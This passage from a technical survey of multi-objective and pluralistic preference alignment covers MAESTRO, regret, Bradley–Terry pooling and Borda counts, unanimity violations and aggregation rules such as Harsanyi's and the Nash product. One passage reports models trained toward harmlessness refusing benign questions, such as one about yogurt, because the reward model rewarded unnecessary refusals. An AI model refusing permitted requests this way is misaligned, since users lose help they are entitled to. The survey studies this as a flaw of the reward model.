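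On summaries, MAESTRO's hypervolume was almost the same as Bone Soups' (1.478 against 1.470), but its results for the worst-served preference weights were worse than Bone Soups'. Lee and colleagues point out that the two rewards for summaries are nearly independent, so there was little trade-off for any method to cover.

MAESTRO uses little GPU time mainly because it trains one model for one epoch. Training a separate model for each of the 11 sets of weights took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per model, so MAESTRO uses about as much GPU time as one ordinary run. The same loop with a fixed distribution would use slightly less.

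To isolate the adversary's effect, Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with versions trained on three fixed distributions. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives. Its advantage was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and large for humour and helpfulness. This is encouraging, but three distributions are a small sample, and a developer could have tuned α further. The paper plots the fixed versions' fronts but doesn't include them in its tables of scores across five runs. Lee and colleagues also couldn't get MO-ODPO to produce a spread of trade-offs with their smaller model and lighter training, so there is no fair comparison between MO-ODPO and MAESTRO.

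When Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models that no method had trained on, MAESTRO still scored higher than the other methods. The rescoring also showed that the original harmlessness reward model gave high scores to unnecessary refusals. Models trained on HH-RLHF and told to prioritise harmlessness had refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" A conditioned model can therefore follow the stated weights perfectly and still serve users badly if the rewards are wrong.

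### Low scores and neglect

A low score for some weights doesn't show that training has neglected them, because their best possible score may also be low. Let V\*(w) be the highest weighted reward that any available policy achieves for weights w. In the earlier three-policy example, the rewards for A and B are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), so V\* is 10 if only one person counts and 5 if both count equally. Each policy's weighted reward is a straight line in w, and V\* is the highest of these lines at each point, so V\* is convex. When objectives conflict, V\* tends to be lowest when the weights are close to equal.

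Suppose a model scores 5 for equal weights and 7 when A's weight is 0.9. The adversary would concentrate on equal weights, where the model is already perfect. With a weight of 0.9 on A, the best possible score is 9, so that is where more training could help. The regret,

V\*(w) − w·J(π)

is 0 for equal weights and 2 for a weight of 0.9.

In MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues found that scores were much higher at the extremes than in the middle. They take this to mean that the adversary concentrates on trade-offs where the objectives conflict, but a model with no regret anywhere could show the same pattern.

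Ranking responses within a batch removes differences in the rewards' units, but it doesn't fix this problem. A good compromise ranks in the middle on both rewards, while a response written for one reward can rank near the top when that reward has all the weight. If the model ignores the weights, every set of weights has the same expected score, so the scores don't help the adversary choose which weights to train on.

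Measuring regret requires an estimate of V\*, which Lee and colleagues' 11 separately trained models could provide at the tested weights. MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded the front from those models, which suggests low regret. But two fronts can match even if one model gives the balanced trade-off to a user who asked for 80% harmlessness, so the models have to be compared at each set of weights. Separately trained models can also fall short of the optimum. In Singh and colleagues' bike-rental test, the conditioned model beat the benchmarks meant to be ideal at high levels of caution, probably because it could also learn from the easier domains that CVaR discards.

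Regret is also an imperfect guide to fairness, because someone can have low regret and still be badly off if every available option is bad for them.

### Sampling rewards without telling the model

If the user's preference is unknown, a developer can train the model to give varied answers and let the user choose. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, draw reward functions at random but don't tell the model which ones they drew. For each prompt the model generates n answers, and each sampled reward function R scores the set by its best member:

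E_R[max(R(y₁), …, R(y_n))]

Suppose there are two equally likely users and two possible answers, each of which satisfies a different user. A model that always gives the same answer scores ½. If the model answers twice (n = 2) and picks each answer half the time, at least one of its attempts suits the user with probability ¾. GX-Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards are equally likely and each accepts a different single answer, the best policy for any n of 2 or more gives every accepted answer equally often.

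Averaging the rewards first can remove the training signal completely. In one experiment, a small model generated integers. One reward function gave higher rewards to integers with the same parity as the last number in the prompt, and the other was its negative. The average reward was zero for every output, so ordinary training made no progress. With the best-of-set objective, the model learned to produce both kinds of answer. In another test, on mathematical problems, the reward functions gave higher rewards to correct solutions of four different lengths. The model learned to produce all four without losing overall accuracy.

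The probabilities of the reward functions still determine whom the model serves. Suppose three reward functions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each rewards only one answer, and the three answers differ. With sets of two answers (n = 2), the formula in the paper gives the first answer a probability of ⅔, the second ⅓ and the third zero. Larger sets spread the probability more evenly and can give the third answer a nonzero probability.

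Whether this variety helps depends on how many answers the user sees. In the example with two equally likely users, a user who sees only one answer is satisfied half the time, which is no more often than if the model always gave the same answer.

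## When the objectives must be learned from people's comparisons

So far, every member objective has been a known function, such as a stakeholder's loss or a reward model's score. In practice, people's utilities are hidden, and developers usually fit a single reward to many people's pooled choices between pairs of responses. Fitting this shared reward averages how badly it predicts each person's choices across the population, rather than how much each person likes a response.

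### What the pooled fit averages

Let u_i(a) be person i's utility for response a, where higher is better. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of paired choices, assumes that person i chooses a over b with probability

σ(u_i(a) − u_i(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 3, the higher-reward response has about a 95% chance. To fit a shared reward r, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons, where σ is the logistic function. DPO minimises the same loss, using the reward implied by its policy.

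Take a single pair of responses. Let s_i be the probability that person i chooses a, and let d = r(a) − r(b) be the learned gap. Person i's expected fitting loss is

−s_i log σ(d) − (1 − s_i) log σ(−d)

and its slope in d is σ(d) − s_i. Averaging the slopes over everyone and setting the result to zero gives

σ(d) = E[s_i] = E[σ(u_i(a) − u_i(b))]

The learned gap therefore reproduces the pooled share of choices for a. Averaging utilities would instead give d = E[u_i(a) − u_i(b)]. The two gaps differ because σ flattens out, so once someone almost always chooses b, liking b even more hardly changes their choices.

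Suppose 60% of people prefer a by 3 and 40% prefer b by 10. The average gap is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, which favours b. But the pooled share choosing a is 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005, or about 0.57, so the learned reward favours a. Dividing everyone's gap by ten reverses the result:

| Gaps for the 60% and the 40% | Average gap | Pooled share choosing a | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −10 | −2.2 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
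| 0.3 and −1 | −0.22 | 0.45 | −0.19 |

The learned gap always lies between the two groups' gaps, so it equals their weighted average under some preference distribution. That distribution puts 79% of the weight on the 60% who prefer a in the first row, and 62% in the second. With only these two responses and the same KL penalty for everyone, the trained policy is still Pareto efficient, but pooling has changed Q without anyone choosing to change it.

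### Near-ties and large gaps

For small gaps, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4, so the pooled share is approximately

½ + ¼ E[u_i(a) − u_i(b)]

The average gap can therefore be estimated from near-ties, and so can the averaged gradient. If people compare a model's behaviour before and after a small change δ in its parameters, person i's gap in favour of the change is about −v_i·δ, where v_i is the gradient of that person's loss. The share who prefer the change is then about ½ − ¼ g·δ, where g is the averaged gradient. This approximation fails when gaps are large, and people with strong preferences lose influence.

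Comparisons between nearly tied responses can even be used to rank responses that are far apart. Suppose nine intermediate responses divide the step from b to a into ten equal parts for every person. Each part has the gaps in the second row of the table. The ten learned gaps add up to −1.9, which has the correct sign and is close to the true average of −2.2. But real responses seldom form such a chain.

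Near-ties also take more data, because the shares are close to one half. With gaps of 0.3 and −1, it takes about 440 comparisons for the expected share to be two standard errors below ½. With gaps a tenth of that size, it takes about 33,000. The method relies on people choosing less consistently when they care less. If everyone always picks the response they like better, 60% choose a however small the gaps are.

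### A Borda count

With more than two responses, the learned reward for a response also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. If p(a, b) is the share of pooled comparisons between a and b in which people choose a, with p(a, a) = ½, the Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over all responses b.

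The proof is short. If the dataset compares all pairs equally often and the reward can take any value for each response, the fit satisfies

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b) for every a

The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher learned reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards to ensure the fit exists, and the penalty doesn't change the order of the responses.

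If people always choose the response they like better, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that person's own ranking, then averages the percentiles. A large benefit therefore counts no more than a small one if both give the response the same percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. Mentioning it might still produce higher average utility, because the students who need the grant gain far more than the others lose. But using percentiles can also protect people from a few users with extreme preferences.

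The learned reward ranks responses by average utility if each person's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The ranking can be different when some responses are much more divisive than others. This can happen even if a majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair.

The choice of comparisons matters too, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type's utilities for responses A, B and C are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average utility. If C makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset and A and B are equally common, the learned reward ranks B first. If C's share rises to 4%, it ranks A first. In 1,519 questions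 from Pew opinion surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking in 20% of cases and the top option in 9%. They estimated the utilities from the survey answers, so these figures depend on their choice model as well as on the opinions.

Pooling can also hide a conflict between objectives. For instance, a reward model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF isn't given a label showing which quality the annotator was judging. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make an assistant give a harmful answer.

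| Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a distribution of scores for each response rather than a single score, and the cautious score is a value near the bottom of that distribution. Choosing responses by the cautious score avoids many that do well on one criterion and badly on the other, so it is a useful warning sign when nobody has recorded the criterion. But the test doesn't include an explicit average of the two separate reward models, so we can't tell how much harm comes from pooling the comparisons and how much from compromising between the criteria at all. The method also attributes inconsistent choices to a hidden difference between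 annotators or criteria, though some of these choices may come from one person choosing at random.

### Pareto efficient rankings and dominated policies

Under these conditions, a reward that can take any value for each response never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, everyone is also more likely to choose a over any third response than to choose b over it, so a has the higher Borda count.

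*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) defines Pareto optimality as a property of a ranking, which must place a above b whenever every person does. This condition compares only pairs of responses. Pareto efficiency of a policy is a different condition, because a policy can be worse for everyone than a mixture of several other responses.

The earlier three-policy example shows the difference if we treat the policies as responses and add a fourth that is slightly worse than the compromise. A and B each provide half the comparisons.

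| Response | A's utility | B's utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.51 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.51 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.55 |
| Worse compromise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.43 |

People unanimously prefer only the compromise to the worse compromise, and the learned ranking preserves that preference. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the compromise, even though a coin flip between the two favourites dominates it. Without the fourth response, the compromise would have had the lowest Borda count of the remaining three.

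A KL penalty doesn't fix this. Under the penalty, an efficient policy has to come from a weighted average of A's and B's utilities. The two favourites have equal learned rewards, so the weights would have to be equal, and the compromise scores lower than both favourites under an equal average.

### How a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

Real reward models can't assign an arbitrary value to each response. Ge and colleagues study the simplest restricted case, where each response has a list of features x and the reward is linear, r(x) = θ·x. They assume that everyone's utility is also linear in the same features. Even so, they prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can rank response B above response A when everyone prefers A. The result holds for every loss that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, as long as some reward gap gives a lower loss than a gap of zero.

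Their construction uses three responses and a slightly shifted copy of each. In the numerical version below, three-quarters of people have utility x₁ + 4x₂ and the rest have utility −x₁. As in Ge and colleagues' model, everyone reports a complete ranking without mistakes.

| Response | Features (x₁, x₂) | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 1.51 |
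| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.76 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| copy of c | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0075 |

In the copies of a and b, x₁ is lower by 0.01. Everyone prefers the copy of c to c itself, but the learned reward is higher for c.

To see why, first leave out the copies. The majority prefers a to b to c, and the minority has the reverse order. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which requires θ to be about (0.76, 0). The features of a and b then leave no room for a positive weight on x₂, although the majority cares about x₂ most. Adding the copies changes θ only slightly, to about (0.75, 0.01), because the unanimous comparison involves a tiny difference in features and so has little effect on the fit. (The published proof gives the majority the utility x₁ + x₂, which doesn't rank the copy of c above c. A larger weight on x₂ corrects it.)

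Averaging the utilities cannot produce this mistake, because the average rises whenever everyone's utility rises. The fit meets the conditions of the earlier theorem about convex losses, since each group's fitting loss is convex in θ, both groups have positive weight, and the averaged gradient is zero. So no other linear reward predicts one group's rankings better without predicting the other's worse. This makes the fit Pareto efficient at predicting choices, but it doesn't imply that people would accept the resulting ranking.

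The reversed pair doesn't necessarily lead to a dominated policy. A policy that simply maximises the learned reward picks a, which nothing dominates because it is the majority's favourite.

With a KL penalty the reversal matters more. Suppose c and its copy c′ are possible responses to the same prompt, and the policy is the best one for the learned reward r with penalty β. Moving a little probability from c to c′ changes person i's penalised objective at the rate

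[u_i(c′) − u_i(c)] + [r(c) − r(c′)]

The first bracket is positive because everyone prefers c′, and the second is positive because the learned reward reverses that preference. A small move therefore helps everyone, even after counting the penalty. In this example the gain is tiny because the two responses are nearly identical.

### Larger models and better-chosen comparisons

More flexible reward models don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still reverse unanimous preferences, as can networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. Their example for polynomials of degree d has d(d+1) + 2 responses, so a more flexible model needs a larger counterexample. They conjecture that transformers with a fixed architecture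 can also reverse unanimous preferences.

They also give a simpler explanation of the failure. When people disagree, a very long θ makes confident predictions that are often wrong, so disagreement limits its length. The direction of θ then depends most on comparisons in common directions, or between responses with very different features. Limiting the length of θ can cause a reversal even with one person. Suppose that person's utility is 0.1x₁ + x₂, θ must have length 1, and the responses are (1, 0), (0, 0) and a third extremely close to (0, 0) in the direction (−1, 1). The best θ is then close to (1, 0), which ranks the third response below (0, 0) even though the person prefers it.

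Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the comparisons. They prove that a fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those on unseen pairs, if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. The result also requires that at least two people have different directions of preference and that the loss meets some mild conditions, which Bradley–Terry satisfies. When the differences are symmetrical in this way, a person's fitting loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that person's utility vector. If θ reversed a unanimous preference, turning θ towards the direction everyone likes would reduce every person's fitting loss, so the best fit can't contain such a reversal.

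Both conditions matter. Even with uniform directions, the failure can return when lengths vary with direction. Developers can rescale the differences to equal length, but covering every direction is much harder when a response has hundreds or thousands of features. The paper contains no bound on how many comparisons an approximate version would need.

Another approach is to require the fitted reward to respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues show that no linear rule can guarantee this if it uses only the winner of each majority vote. Their rule adds the unanimous preferences as constraints, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward can put there and chooses the one with the most majority wins. The rule needs everyone's ranking to be linear in the features, because otherwise there may be no linear reward that satisfies all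 the constraints.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption. They set each response's reward to θ·x plus its own correction, called slack. A linear programme finds the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as their method can keep without a cycle. A cycle occurs when majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

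The slack can't help with new responses, so only θ is useful after training, and θ alone can reverse preferences. Minimising the slack may even choose the wrong direction for θ. In one of the paper's examples, which has one person, four responses and one feature, the θ with the least slack reverses four of the six preferences, while a θ of the opposite sign reverses only two. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each preference that θ alone doesn't satisfy by at least a set margin.

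These methods were tested on a dataset in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial combined 500 topics and used 768 features per statement.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | Seconds to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 2,979 |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 309 |
| Least slack plus a charge on θ | 0.44% | 1.72% | 722 |

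Bradley–Terry reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, and the best method about one in 230. The guarantee of no reversals applies only when the slack is included. These rates were measured on the preferences used for fitting, so they don't show how the methods do on new statements. Unanimity is common enough to measure among five people but would be rare among thousands, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest applying the condition to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and treating each principle as a voter.

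### Recovering average utility

None of these repairs recovers how strongly people feel. If average utility is the target, one anonymous comparison per person is not enough. In the 60–40 example, 57% of choices favour a, although average utility favours b. A population in which everyone prefers a by 0.29 would produce the same share. Because the two populations produce the same data, no method can rank the responses correctly for both. Shirali and colleagues prove this impossibility for any continuous model of choice.

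Repeated comparisons by the same person can separate the two populations. In the 60–40 population, someone who compares a and b twice makes the same choice about 95% of the time, if the errors are independent. In the population where everyone mildly prefers a, the figure is 51%. Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of choices to estimate how much people's gaps vary, then correct the Bradley–Terry prediction:

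E[σ(gap)] ≈ σ(mean gap) + ½ σ″(mean gap) × variance of the gaps

Here σ″ is the second derivative of σ. With gaps of 0.3 and −1, the formula predicts a share of 0.451 for a, close to the true 0.452. With gaps of 3 and −10, it predicts about 1.56, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. The correction therefore works for moderate disagreement but fails for strong disagreement, where it is most needed.

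A very strong preference is hard to measure even when the comparison is repeated many times. A person who prefers b by 10 chooses a only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so a few dozen choices couldn't distinguish that gap from a gap of 20. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions per user and task a platform needs to rank models by average utility, and notes that users may be unwilling to provide them.

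*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes a way to estimate average reward from anonymous choices and how long each one took. It models a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a boundary, so stronger preferences produce faster choices. The method does not require tracking individuals, but slow reading and distraction also affect response times, and the estimate depends on the model separating these effects from weak preferences.

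If developers know every type of user and can ask one person of each type about every pair, an exact method exists. Suppose there are m equally common types, with gaps z₁, …, z_m, and keep only the pairs on which all m people agree. The odds that they all chose a rather than b are

Π σ(z_i) / Π σ(−z_i) = e^(z₁ + … + z_m)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by m gives the average gap exactly. But the method can discard almost all the data. If three types prefer a by 3 and two prefer b by 10, all five agree on only about one comparison in 9,400. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model must discard the disagreements to recover the right answer.

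They tested the agreement method by training Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF conversations with simulated preferences from three types of user, who liked long, short and medium text. Reward models trained on pooled choices agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and those trained on unanimous choices agreed on 93.9%. The figures for DPO were 67.4% and 71.7%. But the simulation redrew the three choices for each pair until they agreed, so the results don't account for the effort of collecting the discarded choices.

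Shirali and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical to train a separate reward model for each type and relabel the dataset using the average of their scores. This method uses the disagreements too and makes the developer's choice of Q explicit, but someone has to identify the types and collect enough data from each.

### Letting people report a conflict

One person may also have several objectives and be unable to choose between two options, such as a faster route and a safer one. Most methods would discard the comparison or force a choice. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets an expert choose either option, call them equal, or answer "incomparable".

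The extra answer makes fitting harder. If two options are identical, "equal" should be the most likely answer. If one is much faster and the other much safer, "incomparable" should be the most likely, whichever is which. The loss for an "incomparable" answer is therefore low at both extremes and higher in between, so it isn't convex. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with these properties has a convex loss for every answer. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a poor fit.

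One model extends Bradley–Terry to several objectives. The chance of a clear preference depends on the total difference in utility, and the chance of "incomparable" rises with how much the differences vary between objectives. Even a developer who knew the answer probabilities exactly couldn't fully determine the objectives. With two objectives, the developer can't tell which is which or exactly how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. For example, utility differences of 2, −1 and −1 on three objectives have the same total and spread as differences of −2, 1 and 1.

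This means that a policy that is efficient for the learned objectives may not be efficient for the true ones. Drago and colleagues assume that utilities are linear in known features and that the learned objectives reproduce the expert's answer probabilities exactly. Under these assumptions, with two objectives, every policy that is best for some positive weights on the learned objectives is also efficient for the true ones. With three, policies from lopsided weights may be only approximately efficient. With more than three, the guarantee covers only nearly equal weights. Maximising the equally weighted average gives an efficient policy for any number of objectives, because the answers identify the total utility. The recovered policies may still miss part of the true Pareto front.

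### Errors in the learned rewards

The theorems about Pareto efficiency apply to whatever objectives the developer supplies. If the learned rewards are wrong, a policy can be Pareto efficient under those rewards and still be worse for everyone than another available policy.

Accurate learned rewards give an approximate guarantee of efficiency. Suppose each person's learned reward is always within κ of their true utility, up to an additive constant. If a policy is efficient for the learned rewards, any alternative leaves at least one person's learned reward the same or lower. That person's true utility can rise by at most 2κ. So no alternative raises everyone's true utility by more than 2κ, although one might still help a single person by far more without harming anyone.

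But κ has to cover every response the policy might give, including unusual ones. Training favors high-scoring responses, so it tends to produce ones that the reward model overrates, like the unnecessary refusals in the MAESTRO experiments. Such a refusal can be Pareto efficient for the learned rewards even if every user would prefer an answer.

Giving each person a separate reward model avoids pooling but makes dominance harder to detect. Suppose 20 people all prefer a to b, and each person's reward model independently ranks the pair correctly 90% of the time. All 20 models are right only 12% of the time. Otherwise, at least one model scores b higher, so a doesn't appear to dominate b. An average of the 20 rewards is more reliable, because independent errors partly cancel. Averaging over more people doesn't remove errors that the models share, such as a bias towards long answers.

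## Choosing an aggregation rule for people who disagree

Even if a developer knew everyone's utilities exactly, many policies would be Pareto efficient, and someone would have to choose among them, for example by averaging. When the members are people, the usual argument for averaging is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the version that AI researchers use. Suppose each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and so does the system that acts for them. Everyone uses the same probabilities. If everyone prefers one lottery to another, the system prefers it too, and if everyone is indifferent, so is the system. Then, up to a constant, the system's utility must be a weighted sum,

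U = w₁u₁ + … + w_m u_m

with no negative weights and the same weights for every outcome.

The proof is short. Because the system is indifferent whenever everyone is, U depends only on the list of people's utilities. A lottery between two outcomes gives each person, and the system, the probability-weighted average of their utilities for the two outcomes, so U must be a linear function of that list. Unanimity then rules out negative weights, since the system would otherwise reject some change that everyone wants.

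Using the same weights on every question prevents a system from rejecting changes that together would benefit everyone. Suppose a system instead favours A on medical questions and B on legal ones, and the two kinds are equally common. It rejects a medical change that would make A worse off by 1 and B better off by 3, and a legal change that would make B worse off by 1 and A better off by 3. Making both changes would leave A and B each better off by 2.

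A well-known objection concerns fairness. If only one of two people, A and B, can have a benefit worth 10 to either of them, an equally weighted sum rates giving it to A the same as tossing a fair coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives B a chance. Anyone who agrees has to drop the assumption that the system's preferences follow expected utility.

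### Weights and units

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because someone who had the same chance of being any member of the group and wanted the highest expected utility would maximise the plain average of the members' utilities. But equal weights don't determine how much each person's preferences count until the utilities share a unit, because u and 10u describe the same preferences.

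For example, suppose a developer divides a fixed budget of training data between A's language and B's, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. The table shows the division that maximises the sum of their utilities when we multiply B's by 1, 2 or 3.

| B's utility multiplied by | A's share of the data | A's utility | B's utility in the original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
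| 2 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.32 | 0.95 |

All three divisions are efficient, since more data for one person means less for the other. B would make the same choices in every row, even between lotteries, so we can't tell from B's choices which row is right.

A developer could rescale each person's utility so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. But this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, and adding an option that one person finds extreme shrinks the gaps between that person's other scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of one person who finds wearing a mask inconvenient and another who would become severely ill if the first didn't wear one. Most people would give more weight to avoiding the illness, but rescaling would treat the two interests as equal. They accept that people's interests can sometimes be compared, but argue that each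 comparison needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide.

### When people also disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows why this matters with the example of a robot that shares a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the cake's colour.

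A system that follows expected utility needs its own probability p that the cake is red. With equal weights, the bet is worth 15 for any p, because exactly one person gets 30. Splitting is worth 20, so the system rejects the bet even though both people prefer it.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. The system's objective can respect unanimity over all the robot's possible policies only if it is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's own expected utilities. Alice's term requires p = 0.9 and Bob's requires p = 0.1, so one of them must have zero weight. The economist Philippe Mongin proved more generally in 1995 that if people differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group preference that follows expected utility can respect unanimity only by copying one person's preferences.

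Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps unanimity and gives up the single shared belief. The system maximises w_A E_A[u_A] + w_B E_B[u_B], where each expectation uses that person's own probabilities. Splitting this sum by what the robot observes, o, gives

Σ_o ( w_A P_A(o) E_A[u_A | o] + w_B P_B(o) E_B[u_B | o] )

The robot can act differently after each observation, so the best policy maximises each bracket separately. After the robot sees o, Alice's weight is w_A P_A(o). If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. The robot gives Alice the whole cake whenever she has more than two-thirds of the weight, so it carries out the bet. If the weights stayed fixed, the robot would either split the cake whatever its colour or always give it all to the same person, except at an exact tie.

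Critch proves that every efficient policy shifts the weights in this way, over any number of steps. The converse requires positive starting weights, because the policy could otherwise miss a chance to help someone with zero weight without hurting anyone else. Averaging gradients with a fixed Q is still valid before deployment, as long as each member objective is that person's expected utility under their own beliefs.

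The shifts can be extreme over a long run. Suppose Alice gives each event in a series a 60% chance and Bob gives each a 40% chance. If 60 of the first 100 events happen, Alice's weight grows to about 3,300 times Bob's. Many people would find it hard to accept that Bob's values then count for almost nothing because Bob's predictions were worse.

The bet is also open to question. Whatever the true probability of a red cake, Alice's and Bob's expected utilities add up to 30 under the bet and 40 under splitting. They both choose the bet only because each expects to win it, and unanimity seems a much weaker reason for a policy when it depends on contradictory beliefs. Critch's theorem assumes that the two know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which excludes disagreements that sharing beliefs would resolve, but not this one. Critch and Russell add that the loser must be willing to honour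 the agreement afterwards.

### Rules that favour the worse-off

Instead of fixing the weights, a developer can let them depend on how well off each person is. The Nash product does this by multiplying people's gains. Let u_i now be person i's gain over a baseline, such as what they would have without an agreement. Maximising the product is the same as maximising Σ log u_i, whose gradient is

Σ ∇u_i / u_i

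Dividing by the sum of the 1/u_i turns this into an averaged gradient. If A's gain is 1 and B's is 4, A gets 80% of the weight. As with Nash-MTL, the units cancel, so in the training-data example the Nash product gives each person half the data in every row.

A point that maximises the product is Pareto efficient if everyone's gain there is positive, because any point that dominated it would have a larger product. The rule can also reach efficient outcomes that no weighted sum selects. In the earlier three-policy example, the products are 10 × 0, 0 × 10 and 4 × 4, so the rule selects the compromise. If the system may randomise, the Nash product is highest at (5, 5), whereas an equally weighted sum is the same for (5, 5) and (10, 0). In an example without randomness from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest.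 The averages are equal, but the first response has the larger Nash product.

The Nash product depends heavily on the baseline and favors whoever has less to lose without an agreement. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours of a shared system's time and value every hour equally. If both would get nothing without an agreement, each gets 50 hours. If failing to agree would also cost B the equivalent of 50 hours, the product becomes t(150 − t), where t is A's time in hours, and is largest when A gets 75. Critch notes that nobody would join an agreement that left them worse off than their best alternative, so a shared system must take some account of baselines.

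The maximin rule maximises the utility of the worst-off person. Its gradient puts all the weight on that person, or divides it among those tied for worst off. In the training-data example, multiplying B's utility by 2 makes B look better off, so maximin gives A 80% of the data, whereas maximising the sum gives A 20%. Like the rule that minimises the largest weighted loss, maximin guarantees only weak efficiency.

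When gains are positive, giving person i a weight proportional to u_i^(−α) covers all three rules. Setting α = 0 gives the plain sum, α = 1 gives the Nash product, and the weights approach those of maximin as α grows. If A gains 1 and the other person gains 4, A's weight is 50% at α = 0, 80% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2.

| Rule | Weight on each person's gradient | Comparisons between people that it needs | Efficiency of the best outcome |
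|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | fixed | sizes of gains | full, if every weight is positive |
| Nash product | proportional to 1/u_i | none, but everyone needs a baseline | full, if everyone gains |
| Maximin | all on the worst-off | sizes of gains and levels of utility | weak |

These guarantees hold for a global maximum. If training stops where one of these gradients is zero, the point is guaranteed only to be Pareto stationary, and Pareto stationarity has limits for neural networks.

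For the Nash product and maximin, u_i should also be a person's average over all requests. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of request. On the first, the system can give A and B either (10, 1) or (4, 4), and on the second either (1, 10) or (4, 4). Both rules choose (4, 4) every time if they are applied to each request separately, but choosing the uneven option each time would give both people an average of 5.5. An equally weighted sum chooses the uneven option even when applied to each request separately, since 11 is more than 8.

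All three rules depend on how strongly people feel, which one anonymous comparison per person can't reveal. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough under some conditions.

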